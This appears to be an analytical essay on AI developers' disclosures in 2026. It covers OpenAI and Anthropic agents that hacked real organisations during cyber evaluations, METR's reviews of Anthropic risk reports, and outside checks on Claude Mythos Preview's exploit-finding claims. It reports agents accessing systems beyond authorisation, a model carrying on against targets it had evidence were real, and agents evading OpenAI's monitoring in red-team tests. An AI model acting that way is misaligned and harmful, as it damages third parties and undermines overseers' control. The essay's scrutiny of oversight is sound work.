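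| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face, which had disclosed the attack by 16 July |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity, linked it to the attack and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI published its first notice | The public |

OpenAI did not mention the events of May, June or early July in its first notice or in the updates of 28 and 29 July. A reader would reasonably have thought that its safeguards had failed without warning, when staff had seen trouble at least three times. In August OpenAI said that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood in early July that the agents were communicating with one another, or why that mattered. That helps to explain why the tests resumed, but not why the public notice left out the takeover of 5 July,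 which responders already knew about, although the investigators may not yet have connected it to the attack on Hugging Face.

The notice was also partly an advertisement. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, stressed its models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited security teams to apply for access.

OpenAI published the fuller report it had promised, including the missed warnings, which are embarrassing and which few outsiders could have discovered. By then it was under pressure from members of Congress, who had demanded details on 10 August. *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) records that Casar still thought OpenAI's answers insufficient, partly because it had not released its logs.

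### Anthropic's changing explanation

Anthropic began searching its own tests for similar incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found three in which Claude models had accessed real organisations' systems without authorisation. It started notifying those organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet for longer, whereas OpenAI's victim had gone public before OpenAI knew it was responsible. That makes Anthropic's admission better evidence of candour, though admitting to such an incident was presumably less risky once a competitor had done so.

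Anthropic's explanation of the incidents was less reliable. The company wrote that a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, and that Claude mistook the real systems for part of the exercise because it had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Anthropic therefore considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test).

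In a letter of 10 August, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), 22 members of Congress identified the weakness in Anthropic's claim about what Claude believed. The claim seemed to rest on the reasoning that Claude had written out during the tests, and the company's own research had found that such reasoning often omits what drives a model's behaviour.

In its letter of reply on 24 August, Anthropic blamed the misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it publicly identified, besides the security failure, two problems in the models themselves: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. On 9 September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it withdrew its July claim and admitted that it had been too confident in inferring what Claude believed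 from what Claude had written.

Anthropic changed its mind after experiments in which researchers restarted the models from points partway through the original tests and edited the evidence the models saw. In the incident that worried the company most, clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what Claude did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had taken some comfort from its newest model stopping by itself after identifying its target as real. When researchers reran that test, the model usually carried on, so the original outcome may have been luck.

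The reruns were themselves behavioural tests, and they were more informative than Anthropic's examination of the models' internal activity, which the company described as weak evidence. Seth and Sankarapu's argument could lead readers to underrate well-designed behavioural tests. But the researchers who did the reruns already knew which behaviour to look for, and Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed a problem this severe.

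Anthropic's letter to Congress mentioned its follow-up experiments but gave very little information about the results, according to Casar's reply of 2 September, released by the Office of Rep. Casar. The post that contradicted the letter came only a week after it, so some researchers at the company had probably begun to doubt the official explanation by the time it was sent to Congress. Ethan Perez, a senior researcher at Anthropic, said publicly that the letter was a mistake and did not reflect the company's best understanding of the incidents. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei agreed Anthropic could have handled it better. This evidence doesn't show whether the people who wrote the letter had seen the researchers' findings. If they hadn't, Anthropic made a confident statement to Congress without asking the people best placed to check it.

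A fourth incident, from January, was in a set of transcripts that Anthropic's first search missed. Anthropic came across those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, so it is unclear whether it knew about the incident when Casar asked if there were others and received an answer he considered incomplete. Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to roughly 481 million and found no other case as serious.

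Casar also asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July. Anthropic had said in its July notice that neither company knew about the misconfiguration until that week's review. OpenAI's first notice did not mention earlier warnings either, and outsiders learned of them only because OpenAI later disclosed them. Anthropic has agreed to let METR read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

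## Reassurances checked by outsiders: Anthropic's risk reports

METR was checking Anthropic's claims about risk well before the hacking incidents came to light. It published five reviews of the company's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and had access to nonpublic material from Anthropic for each one.

| Review | Subject | What METR could see | What the public could not see |
|---|---|---|---|
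| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Full drafts of Anthropic's report, and information from staff | Passages Anthropic cut from its report |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The full report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Five passages of the report |
| May 2026 | Automation of research by Claude Opus 4.6 | The survey questions, an internal review and some monitoring results | The supporting documents |
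| October 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Anthropic's internal version of its report | That internal version |
| November 2026 | Automation of research by models up to mid-July | The private report, data on unreleased models and about 15 interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim by Samuel Bowman and colleagues that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low, and drew on redacted and unredacted drafts. Bowman said in a talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, that METR could also ask many parts of the company for information directly, and that it disagreed on some details but agreed with the conclusion. Anthropic (2025) redacted passages that it thought would help people misuse its models, or would reveal commercial secrets for too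 little public benefit, and asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR warned afterwards that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

In March, METR reviewed two versions of the report on Opus 4.6, the one it had received on 11 February and a revised one from 3 March. METR (2026) advised readers to refer to the review of the first version. That review is the right one for judging Anthropic's credibility, because the revised report shows what the company writes after an expert has complained, which is a poor guide to what it writes otherwise.

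### A survey of sixteen employees

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. One worry is that AI could speed up the creation of more powerful AI so much that safety work couldn't keep pace. Opus 4.6 was too capable for most of Anthropic's tests of how well a model works on its own, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the survey was too weak to serve as the main evidence.

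The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, all 16 would have picked that answer, even though 40% is far above "very low". METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

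Five of the 16 initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It did not follow up with the other 11, some of whom could also have misread the question, by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic meant. Because Anthropic followed up only on the high answers, this process could lower the estimate but not raise it. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations.

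Anthropic then wrote in the risk report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly said so. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but someone who answered a different question can't be counted as a "no" to this one. METR suggested saying that one participant had not directly answered and that the other 15, after the follow-up, put the chance below 50%. The number of reassuring answers rose from 11 in the survey to 15 after the messages and, in effect, to 16 in the report.

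One answer out of 16 makes little difference to the overall risk, and METR didn't think the miscount changed the conclusion. The mistake doesn't look like a cover-up, since Anthropic had mentioned the five dissenting answers in the model's system card and told METR about the missing one. But nobody could have found the mistake by reading the public documents. METR expected Anthropic to correct it, and dropped the complaint from a second version of its review that took the expected changes into account.

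The survey's wording may also have influenced employees' answers. They could see from its title and opening line that Anthropic would use the answers to decide whether the model had reached the company's next danger level for AI research. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered these problems minor. It was more troubled by relying on such a survey at all, because its own trials with software developers had shown that people are bad at judging how much AI affects their work.

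METR's most far-reaching objection was that whether a model could fully replace a researcher was the wrong question for Anthropic to ask. If AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while people only decided what to study, researchers would not be fully replaced, but research could still go much faster. That speed-up alone could bring about the dangers Anthropic was trying to rule out.

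METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. According to METR's summary of its original review (2026), it would probably have disagreed based on the risk report's evidence alone. It was persuaded partly by its own tests of Opus 4.6, and partly because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. Anthropic didn't have this evidence from public use when it made the claim in February, and nobody will have it for a model that a company only uses internally. So Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but its report didn't give readers a good reason to believe the claim.

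Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review, and did neither. It also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This made the veto power less of a problem, because outsiders would have noticed if the review had never appeared. A company can hide a bad review much more easily when nobody knows it exists, as with the silent firms in Dye's model.

The October review was much more limited. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. A reviewer who sees only the company's own argument can spot bad reasoning but has little chance of discovering that a factual statement is false. As before, Anthropic had a veto and the right to redact but used neither. METR made small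 changes after hearing from the company but kept its conclusions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up the company's research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI allows the company to make two years of progress in one. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In its public report of August 2026, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

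*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares Anthropic's published report with the private version, in which the company expressed more doubt. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

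The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, since 1.97 is less than 2. It was misleading because it left out how close the guess was to the threshold and how uncertain Anthropic was about it. If the true figure follows a bell curve around 1.97 with a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, the chance that it is above 2 is about 46%. Anthropic suspected that its estimate was too high, which would lower that chance. But a reader who saw only "not yet" could not tell that the estimate was close to 2, because the same words would have been true of a speed-up of 1.2.

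This is a fairly clear case of selective disclosure, though it doesn't prove that anyone at Anthropic meant to mislead. It is also harder to excuse than most of the company's redactions. A list of the methods that sped up research could help a competitor, but it is difficult to see what one would gain from knowing that Anthropic thought it might have passed its own threshold.

METR still agreed that the models Anthropic had by 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. The two judgements are consistent because the threshold is meant as an early warning, which is useful only if a company reaches it while the risk is still low. Faster research leaves less time to make each new model safe, but it doesn't make the existing models capable of causing a disaster.

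METR also made its own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models by October. According to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the company's combined benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, but it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

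These later figures don't show whether the August statement was wrong when Anthropic made it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic trained two of the unreleased models in METR's data after July, and Mowshowitz notes that the newest internal models raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. AI may also account for only part of the speed-up. Rodriguez gives METR's best guess as about 80%. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has multiplied the pace by about 1.8.

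Outsiders could hardly have worked any of this out themselves. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that there was one jump, when Mythos appeared, and no lasting change in the rate of progress. Ruling that out requires the unreleased models' scores.

METR's findings are also relevant to the February survey, because Anthropic had based its reassurance that month mainly on employees' opinions. Employees who used the most capable internal model said, on average, that it made them around 12 times as productive. METR thought the company's progress had only doubled. Both could be true, because an employee may write code much faster and still have to wait for an experiment to finish. But METR found these self-reports hard to interpret.

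### The dispute over redactions

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic cut some evidence, including METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat. He accepted that they made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would give away commercially sensitive information and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the dangers that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the pros and cons. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

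The safety argument for the redactions is plausible, but a developer that cared only about staying ahead of its competitors would black out the same pages and could give the same explanation. The redactions therefore reveal very little about Anthropic's motives. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, which were alarming. This counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour, because a company that only wanted to look safe would have fought hardest over those conclusions.

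The redactions prevent the public from checking how METR interpreted the hidden evidence. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. Another team might have read it differently, but no other team can look at it. Readers can't argue about the data as they could with an ordinary scientific paper, so they have to trust METR's judgement on the points where its own staff were least sure.

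On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models. Under the policy, the threshold applies if the company either observes the speed-up or expects it.

The threshold applies whether a speed-up is expected or observed, but only an observed one would cast doubt on what Anthropic said in August. By citing an expected speed-up, the company could accept that it had reached the threshold without admitting that its August statement had been wrong. This may simply reflect what it knew, since its private estimate in August was just under 2, its models were improving, and a careful company would act before it was certain. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues'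 report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

### The missing biological filters

Anthropic admitted in its August report that its biological-weapons filters had not been running on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when it first released models with those filters, until April 2026. The Next Web put the number of conversations at 133 million, or roughly 400,000 a day. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic also retroactively raised its risk rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, although the new rating was still no higher than "low".

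So some of the filters were off when Anthropic published its February report, which included chapters on these weapons. METR could not have caught the problem in its May review, because it didn't examine those chapters and said it lacked the expertise to judge that field. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a pilot review of the February report, but Anthropic itself disclosed the problem.

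In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that the August report moderately improved his opinion of Anthropic. He had expected the company to have made mistakes at least as bad as the ones it disclosed, but he hadn't expected it to admit them all. His improved opinion depends on Anthropic not having silently left out the worst ones.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that Anthropic reports every serious lapse and that it reports only those it expects to come out anyway. Under the first policy, it would certainly have disclosed the missing filters. Under the second, it might have had a 40% chance of disclosing them, since many people could have leaked the story. The admission then raises the probability of the first policy from 50% to about 71%. The rise would be smaller if Anthropic expected few people to notice the admission, which was in the fourth section of a 186-page report.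 Most of the press coverage led with the misalignment rating instead.

Admitting a lapse can make a company look more honest while giving readers reason to doubt the accuracy of its report. Anthropic took eleven months to notice that an important safeguard wasn't running. If such lapses began at random, about once a year, and each took eleven months to find, there would be a 60% chance on any given day that at least one was going undetected. Even a completely honest risk report would then probably be wrong about one of the safeguards it described.

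The admission about the filters is also weak evidence that Anthropic is right on other subjects, just as the damaging parts of the confession in *Williamson* did not make the rest more credible. In this report, Anthropic was frank about its filters in one chapter and still wrote "not yet by a factor of 2" in another.

### What METR depends on

All of METR's evidence about Anthropic's internal work came from Anthropic. For the November assessment, the company gave METR most of the data it asked for, but refused a few requests it considered too sensitive. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. METR was therefore in a weaker position than the engineering colleges in Gujarat, which took their own readings from the same chimneys. If Anthropic had given METR false benchmark scores, METR might have noticed that they didn't fit the interviews,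 but it had no independent measurements to compare them with.

METR gets its funding from donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, so it depends on AI companies for access rather than for money. The risk of losing that access doesn't seem to have made METR timid in its reviews. It called the evidence for one reassurance inadequate and said another statement was less informative than it should have been. But it accepted Anthropic's overall risk rating in both cases, and nobody has yet seen whether a reviewer keeps its access after rejecting one.

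Anthropic has since loosened its control. In October 2026 it gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They still could not see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of its models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company's promise that it cannot veto what METR publishes under this arrangement. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. McCandlish described the November assessment as separate work that began well before the arrangement, so the heavy redactions in that assessment don't show how the new rules will work.

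CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that other reviewers get less than METR does. SecureBio, which is now examining the August chapter on chemical and biological weapons, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Days earlier, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could say, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. The companies also choose their reviewers. Anthropic compares its new arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside large banks, but a bank can't choose its examiners or refuse them entry.

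Anthropic volunteered for outside review, and a developer with more to hide would be less likely to do so, so METR's findings can't be assumed to hold for the rest of the industry. Competitors whose reports no outsider has examined may have had problems similar to the miscounted survey or the missing filters, so these don't show that Anthropic is more careless. METR's agreement that Anthropic's risks were low also doesn't show that other developers' reassurances are sound.

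Some competitors have allowed checks of similar depth, though mostly for METR's own assessments rather than for a claim-by-claim review of a company's report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study in which Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic, and which assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the participating companies. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

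OpenAI has also let outsiders attack the system it uses to watch its internal agents. METR reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that one of its researchers and one from the research group Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system with deep access. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, when they began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

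METR says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its list does not include xAI or any Chinese developer.

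## A warning checked by outsiders: Claude Mythos Preview

METR's reviews tested reassurances, but outsiders have also been able to test a warning. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at breaking into software to put on general sale.

### What Anthropic claimed and whom it let in

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described Mythos Preview as a leap forward in finding vulnerabilities (program flaws that an attacker could use) and building exploits (working code that uses those flaws). Anthropic said that the model had by then turned up thousands of high-severity flaws, and that every major operating system and browser had some of them. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon, possibly to people who would not use them safely, and warned that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

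Project Glasswing was Anthropic's plan for giving defenders a head start. It had 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet the company's security requirements.

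Anthropic promised participants up to $100m in usage credits. After the preview, they would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they fed into the model and $125 for every million it generated. The company also gave $4m to open-source groups and pledged to report publicly on the results within 90 days. Because Anthropic sets its own prices, the face value of the credits doesn't show what the offer cost the company, which makes Glasswing hard to judge as a costly signal.

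The announcement combined several claims, and some have held up better than others.

| Claim in April 2026 | Verdict by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is far better than earlier models at building exploits | Confirmed |
| It finds serious flaws that people and older tools had missed for years | Confirmed |
| It is also a leap over earlier models at finding flaws | Probably overstated |
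| It has found thousands of high-severity flaws | Probably true, but Anthropic overstated how reliable the model's severity ratings were |
| Other developers will soon have similar abilities | Confirmed in part |
| Releasing it without stronger safeguards would be dangerous | Untestable so far |

### Attacks on simulated networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the first independent test results. AISI is a government body with no product to sell, although it depends on developers for early access to their models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* includes results from capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system to retrieve something hidden there. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

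These challenges test skills separately, whereas a real attack strings many steps together. AISI had therefore built a simulation called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company's network that it thought would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It got through 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It couldn't complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so the failure is little evidence of how well it could attack the equipment itself.

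Nobody was defending these networks, and they lacked security tools that real companies often have. AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. It had also given the model access to the network and told it to attack. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it was inside, but said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

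In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, again with no defenders. By then AISI had also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten attempts each are too few to tell which of these models is better. If two equally good models had nine successes between them, chance alone would produce a split of six to three or wider about 37% of the time. Cooling Tower is slightly better evidence that the newer version was ahead, since no other model had finished it.

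### Building exploits

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) made a firmer comparison by combining about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. Epoch AI found that some of these sceptics were citing results for an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing's members had received a much stronger one. AISI's April results, the first outside check, also came from the early version and so understated what the product could do. On several other benchmarks, both models scored close to the maximum, which hid any difference between them.

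Anthropic's own tests support the same conclusion. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes giving Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Opus 4.6 had found these flaws earlier, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, had since fixed them. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Because both models started from known flaws, the gap can't be due to one of them being better at finding flaws.

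In a second test, the researchers ran their models on about 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst failure each model could cause. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 did not take complete control of any. Anthropic ran both tests itself, but public benchmarks now also show a large gain, so its claim of such a gain is the best supported of its claims.

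GPT-5.5 also confirms part of Anthropic's forecast that others would catch up. Within weeks of the announcement, it had equalled the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's main simulation. In June Anthropic made the forecast more precise, saying it expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. The 6-month mark came only in December 2026.

### Whether cheaper models could find the same flaws

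The claim about finding flaws met a stronger objection. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported tests by his company, AISLE, which sells a rival AI system for finding and fixing flaws and so benefits if customers think they don't need Mythos. AISLE showed eight small or cheap models the code containing two flaws that Anthropic had showcased, a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. All eight models, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens, recognised the FreeBSD flaw, but only one of the eight fully explained the OpenBSD flaw.

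AISLE had done most of the searching for the small models it tested. Anthropic, by contrast, had given Mythos Preview whole projects and little more than a request to find a vulnerability. It ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for just under $20,000 in total, which produced the showcased finding and several dozen others. Fort acknowledged that his tests did not show that small models could find and exploit such flaws by themselves.

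Two days after the announcement, AISLE added a test prompted by a critic. It ran six of the models three times on the faulty FreeBSD code and three times on the corrected version. They flagged the faulty code in all 18 runs, but they also flagged the corrected code in 12 of 18. The models were therefore only 1.5 times as likely to flag the faulty code as the corrected code, and a maintainer who acted on every flag would have wasted a lot of time.

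Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested whether five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, could find the two flaws without hints. For each flaw, Semgrep gave every model the whole file that contained it and ran the model eight times. None of the 80 runs produced a fully correct finding. The models came closer when Semgrep narrowed the search to the faulty function, but Opus 4.6, for example, fully explained the OpenBSD flaw in only one of eight runs. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, recommended combining AI with conventional scanning and described this result as not unwelcome.

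Semgrep's experiment doesn't prove that older models couldn't find these flaws. A model that finds a flaw in one run out of five has a 17% chance of missing it in eight straight runs. Semgrep also had no results for Mythos Preview on the same files, so it could not show how much better the newer model was. Vidoc Security, another security vendor, had more success with public models. It reported that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw and that Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD one, for less than $30 per file. Both models only partly reproduced two other flaws that Anthropic had publicised.

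AISLE then answered the complaint about hand-picked code. In *System Over Model*, Fort described a simple scanner that has a cheap model read every file in a project and then recheck its own findings. With it, six models detected the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the corrected file only once. The likelihood ratio rose from 1.5 to 13, though some of the models were different. Much of the improvement probably came from the software around the models.

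AISLE also ran the scanner on the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files. The scan flagged hundreds of possible flaws. AISLE checked the 30 to 40 most promising and reported several real ones, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. All this work cost under $100. AISLE scanned OpenBSD too, but Fort did not report finding the showcased OpenBSD flaw this way.

So older and cheaper models could find at least some of the flaws Anthropic showcased, if somebody built a good enough system around them. Anthropic never denied that earlier models could find flaws, but its announcement presented finding and exploiting them as one leap, and the evidence for a leap in finding them is much weaker. Even Semgrep, which criticised AISLE's method, said in *Mythos* that the biggest advance was in building exploits. Epoch AI thought that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was mainly that it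 raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. That could still matter a great deal in practice, because people have to check whatever a model reports.

### curl and Firefox

Tests on showcased flaws have a weakness: everyone knows there is something to find. Maintainers who ran Mythos Preview on their own software didn't know that in advance, and two of them reached very different conclusions.

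curl is a tool for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, recounts that he, as its lead developer, accepted an offer of access to the model but never received it. Someone who did have access scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for him and sent a report in May. It listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team decided that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability of low severity. He saw no evidence that Mythos found problems any better than earlier AI tools, and concluded that the hype had been mostly marketing, as many other critics did.

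Stenberg doesn't sell a competing product, though his project uses several, including AISLE's. Those AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg pointed out that Mythos Preview was therefore searching code whose easy flaws had already been fixed, and said it might do much better on other projects. He also praised the report's descriptions of about 20 lesser bugs.

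Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla's announcement that version 150 of the browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview. An earlier scan with Opus 4.6 had led to 22 security fixes in version 148, so Mythos found about 12 times as many flaws in a browser that AI had already checked. Mozilla was collaborating with Anthropic, which gives it some reason to speak well of the model, but it would gain little from inventing vulnerabilities in its own browser.

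The comparison doesn't isolate the model's contribution, because Mozilla may have searched much harder the second time. If Mozilla had spent six times as much, a model only twice as productive per dollar would have found about 12 times as many flaws. Epoch AI raises the same problem with industry-wide figures. The number of high and critical vulnerabilities published by 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had just handed out credits worth up to $100m for finding them.

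Mozilla also said it had seen no bugs that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. No team of elite researchers had found those 271 flaws first, though, and Anthropic had claimed only that AI could now surpass all but the most skilled people.

The two projects' results probably differ more because of the software than because of either maintainer's honesty. A browser is far larger than curl and does far more, and Mozilla's engineers worked with AI models for months, while Stenberg received the results of an initial scan that someone else ran. Anyone who had seen only one of these reports would have badly misjudged the model.

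### Counting the thousands

When Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity flaws, outsiders could check very few of them. More than 99% were still unfixed, and publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead offered as evidence a sample of 198 of the model's reports. Security contractors had reviewed them and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases.

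The rate fell when reviewers checked more findings. On 22 May Anthropic published an update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), on its scans of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They found that 90.6% were real flaws but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating.

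With 198 reports, chance could explain an error of four or five percentage points, but not a fall of nearly 27. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the May standard was, if anything, easier to meet, because a flaw the model rated critical still counted if reviewers rated it only high. The April sample was evidently not typical of the model's findings. Anthropic had warned that its estimate depended on the sample's results holding for the rest of the findings, and it published the lower figure itself.

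Even at the lower rate, "thousands" looks right. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 serious flaws in open-source software by late May. If the unchecked findings were confirmed at the same rate as the checked ones, the total would be nearly 3,900. Anthropic also said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software, but the public has to rely on Anthropic and the partners for that figure.

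In April, Anthropic also gave outsiders a way to check some of its secret findings later. It published a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for various unreleased reports on software flaws. Nobody can feasibly write a different document with the same fingerprint, so once Anthropic releases a report, anyone can confirm that the company had it in April and hasn't altered it since. The fingerprint doesn't show that the flaw was serious, or that the model found it without help. Anthropic has at most 135 days to release each report, but the countdown starts only when it tells the software's maintainer about the flaw.

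Many flaws have not reached that point. VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software vulnerabilities, has repeatedly compared Anthropic's statements with public records. In an early count, it found 40 official vulnerability records that credited Anthropic's researchers, only one of which explicitly mentioned Glasswing. In June, it noted that Anthropic claimed 88 published security advisories, while Anthropic's public ledger listed 27 fixed flaws. In a later check, VulnCheck found that Anthropic had told maintainers about less than 10% of its findings, and that maintainers had fixed 18 of the published flaws before Anthropic reported them.

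Anthropic's running totals have had problems too. Three fell between October and November because many of the reported findings were duplicates, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). These errors inflated some totals, but they look like poor bookkeeping and give no reason to think that the company made up flaws.

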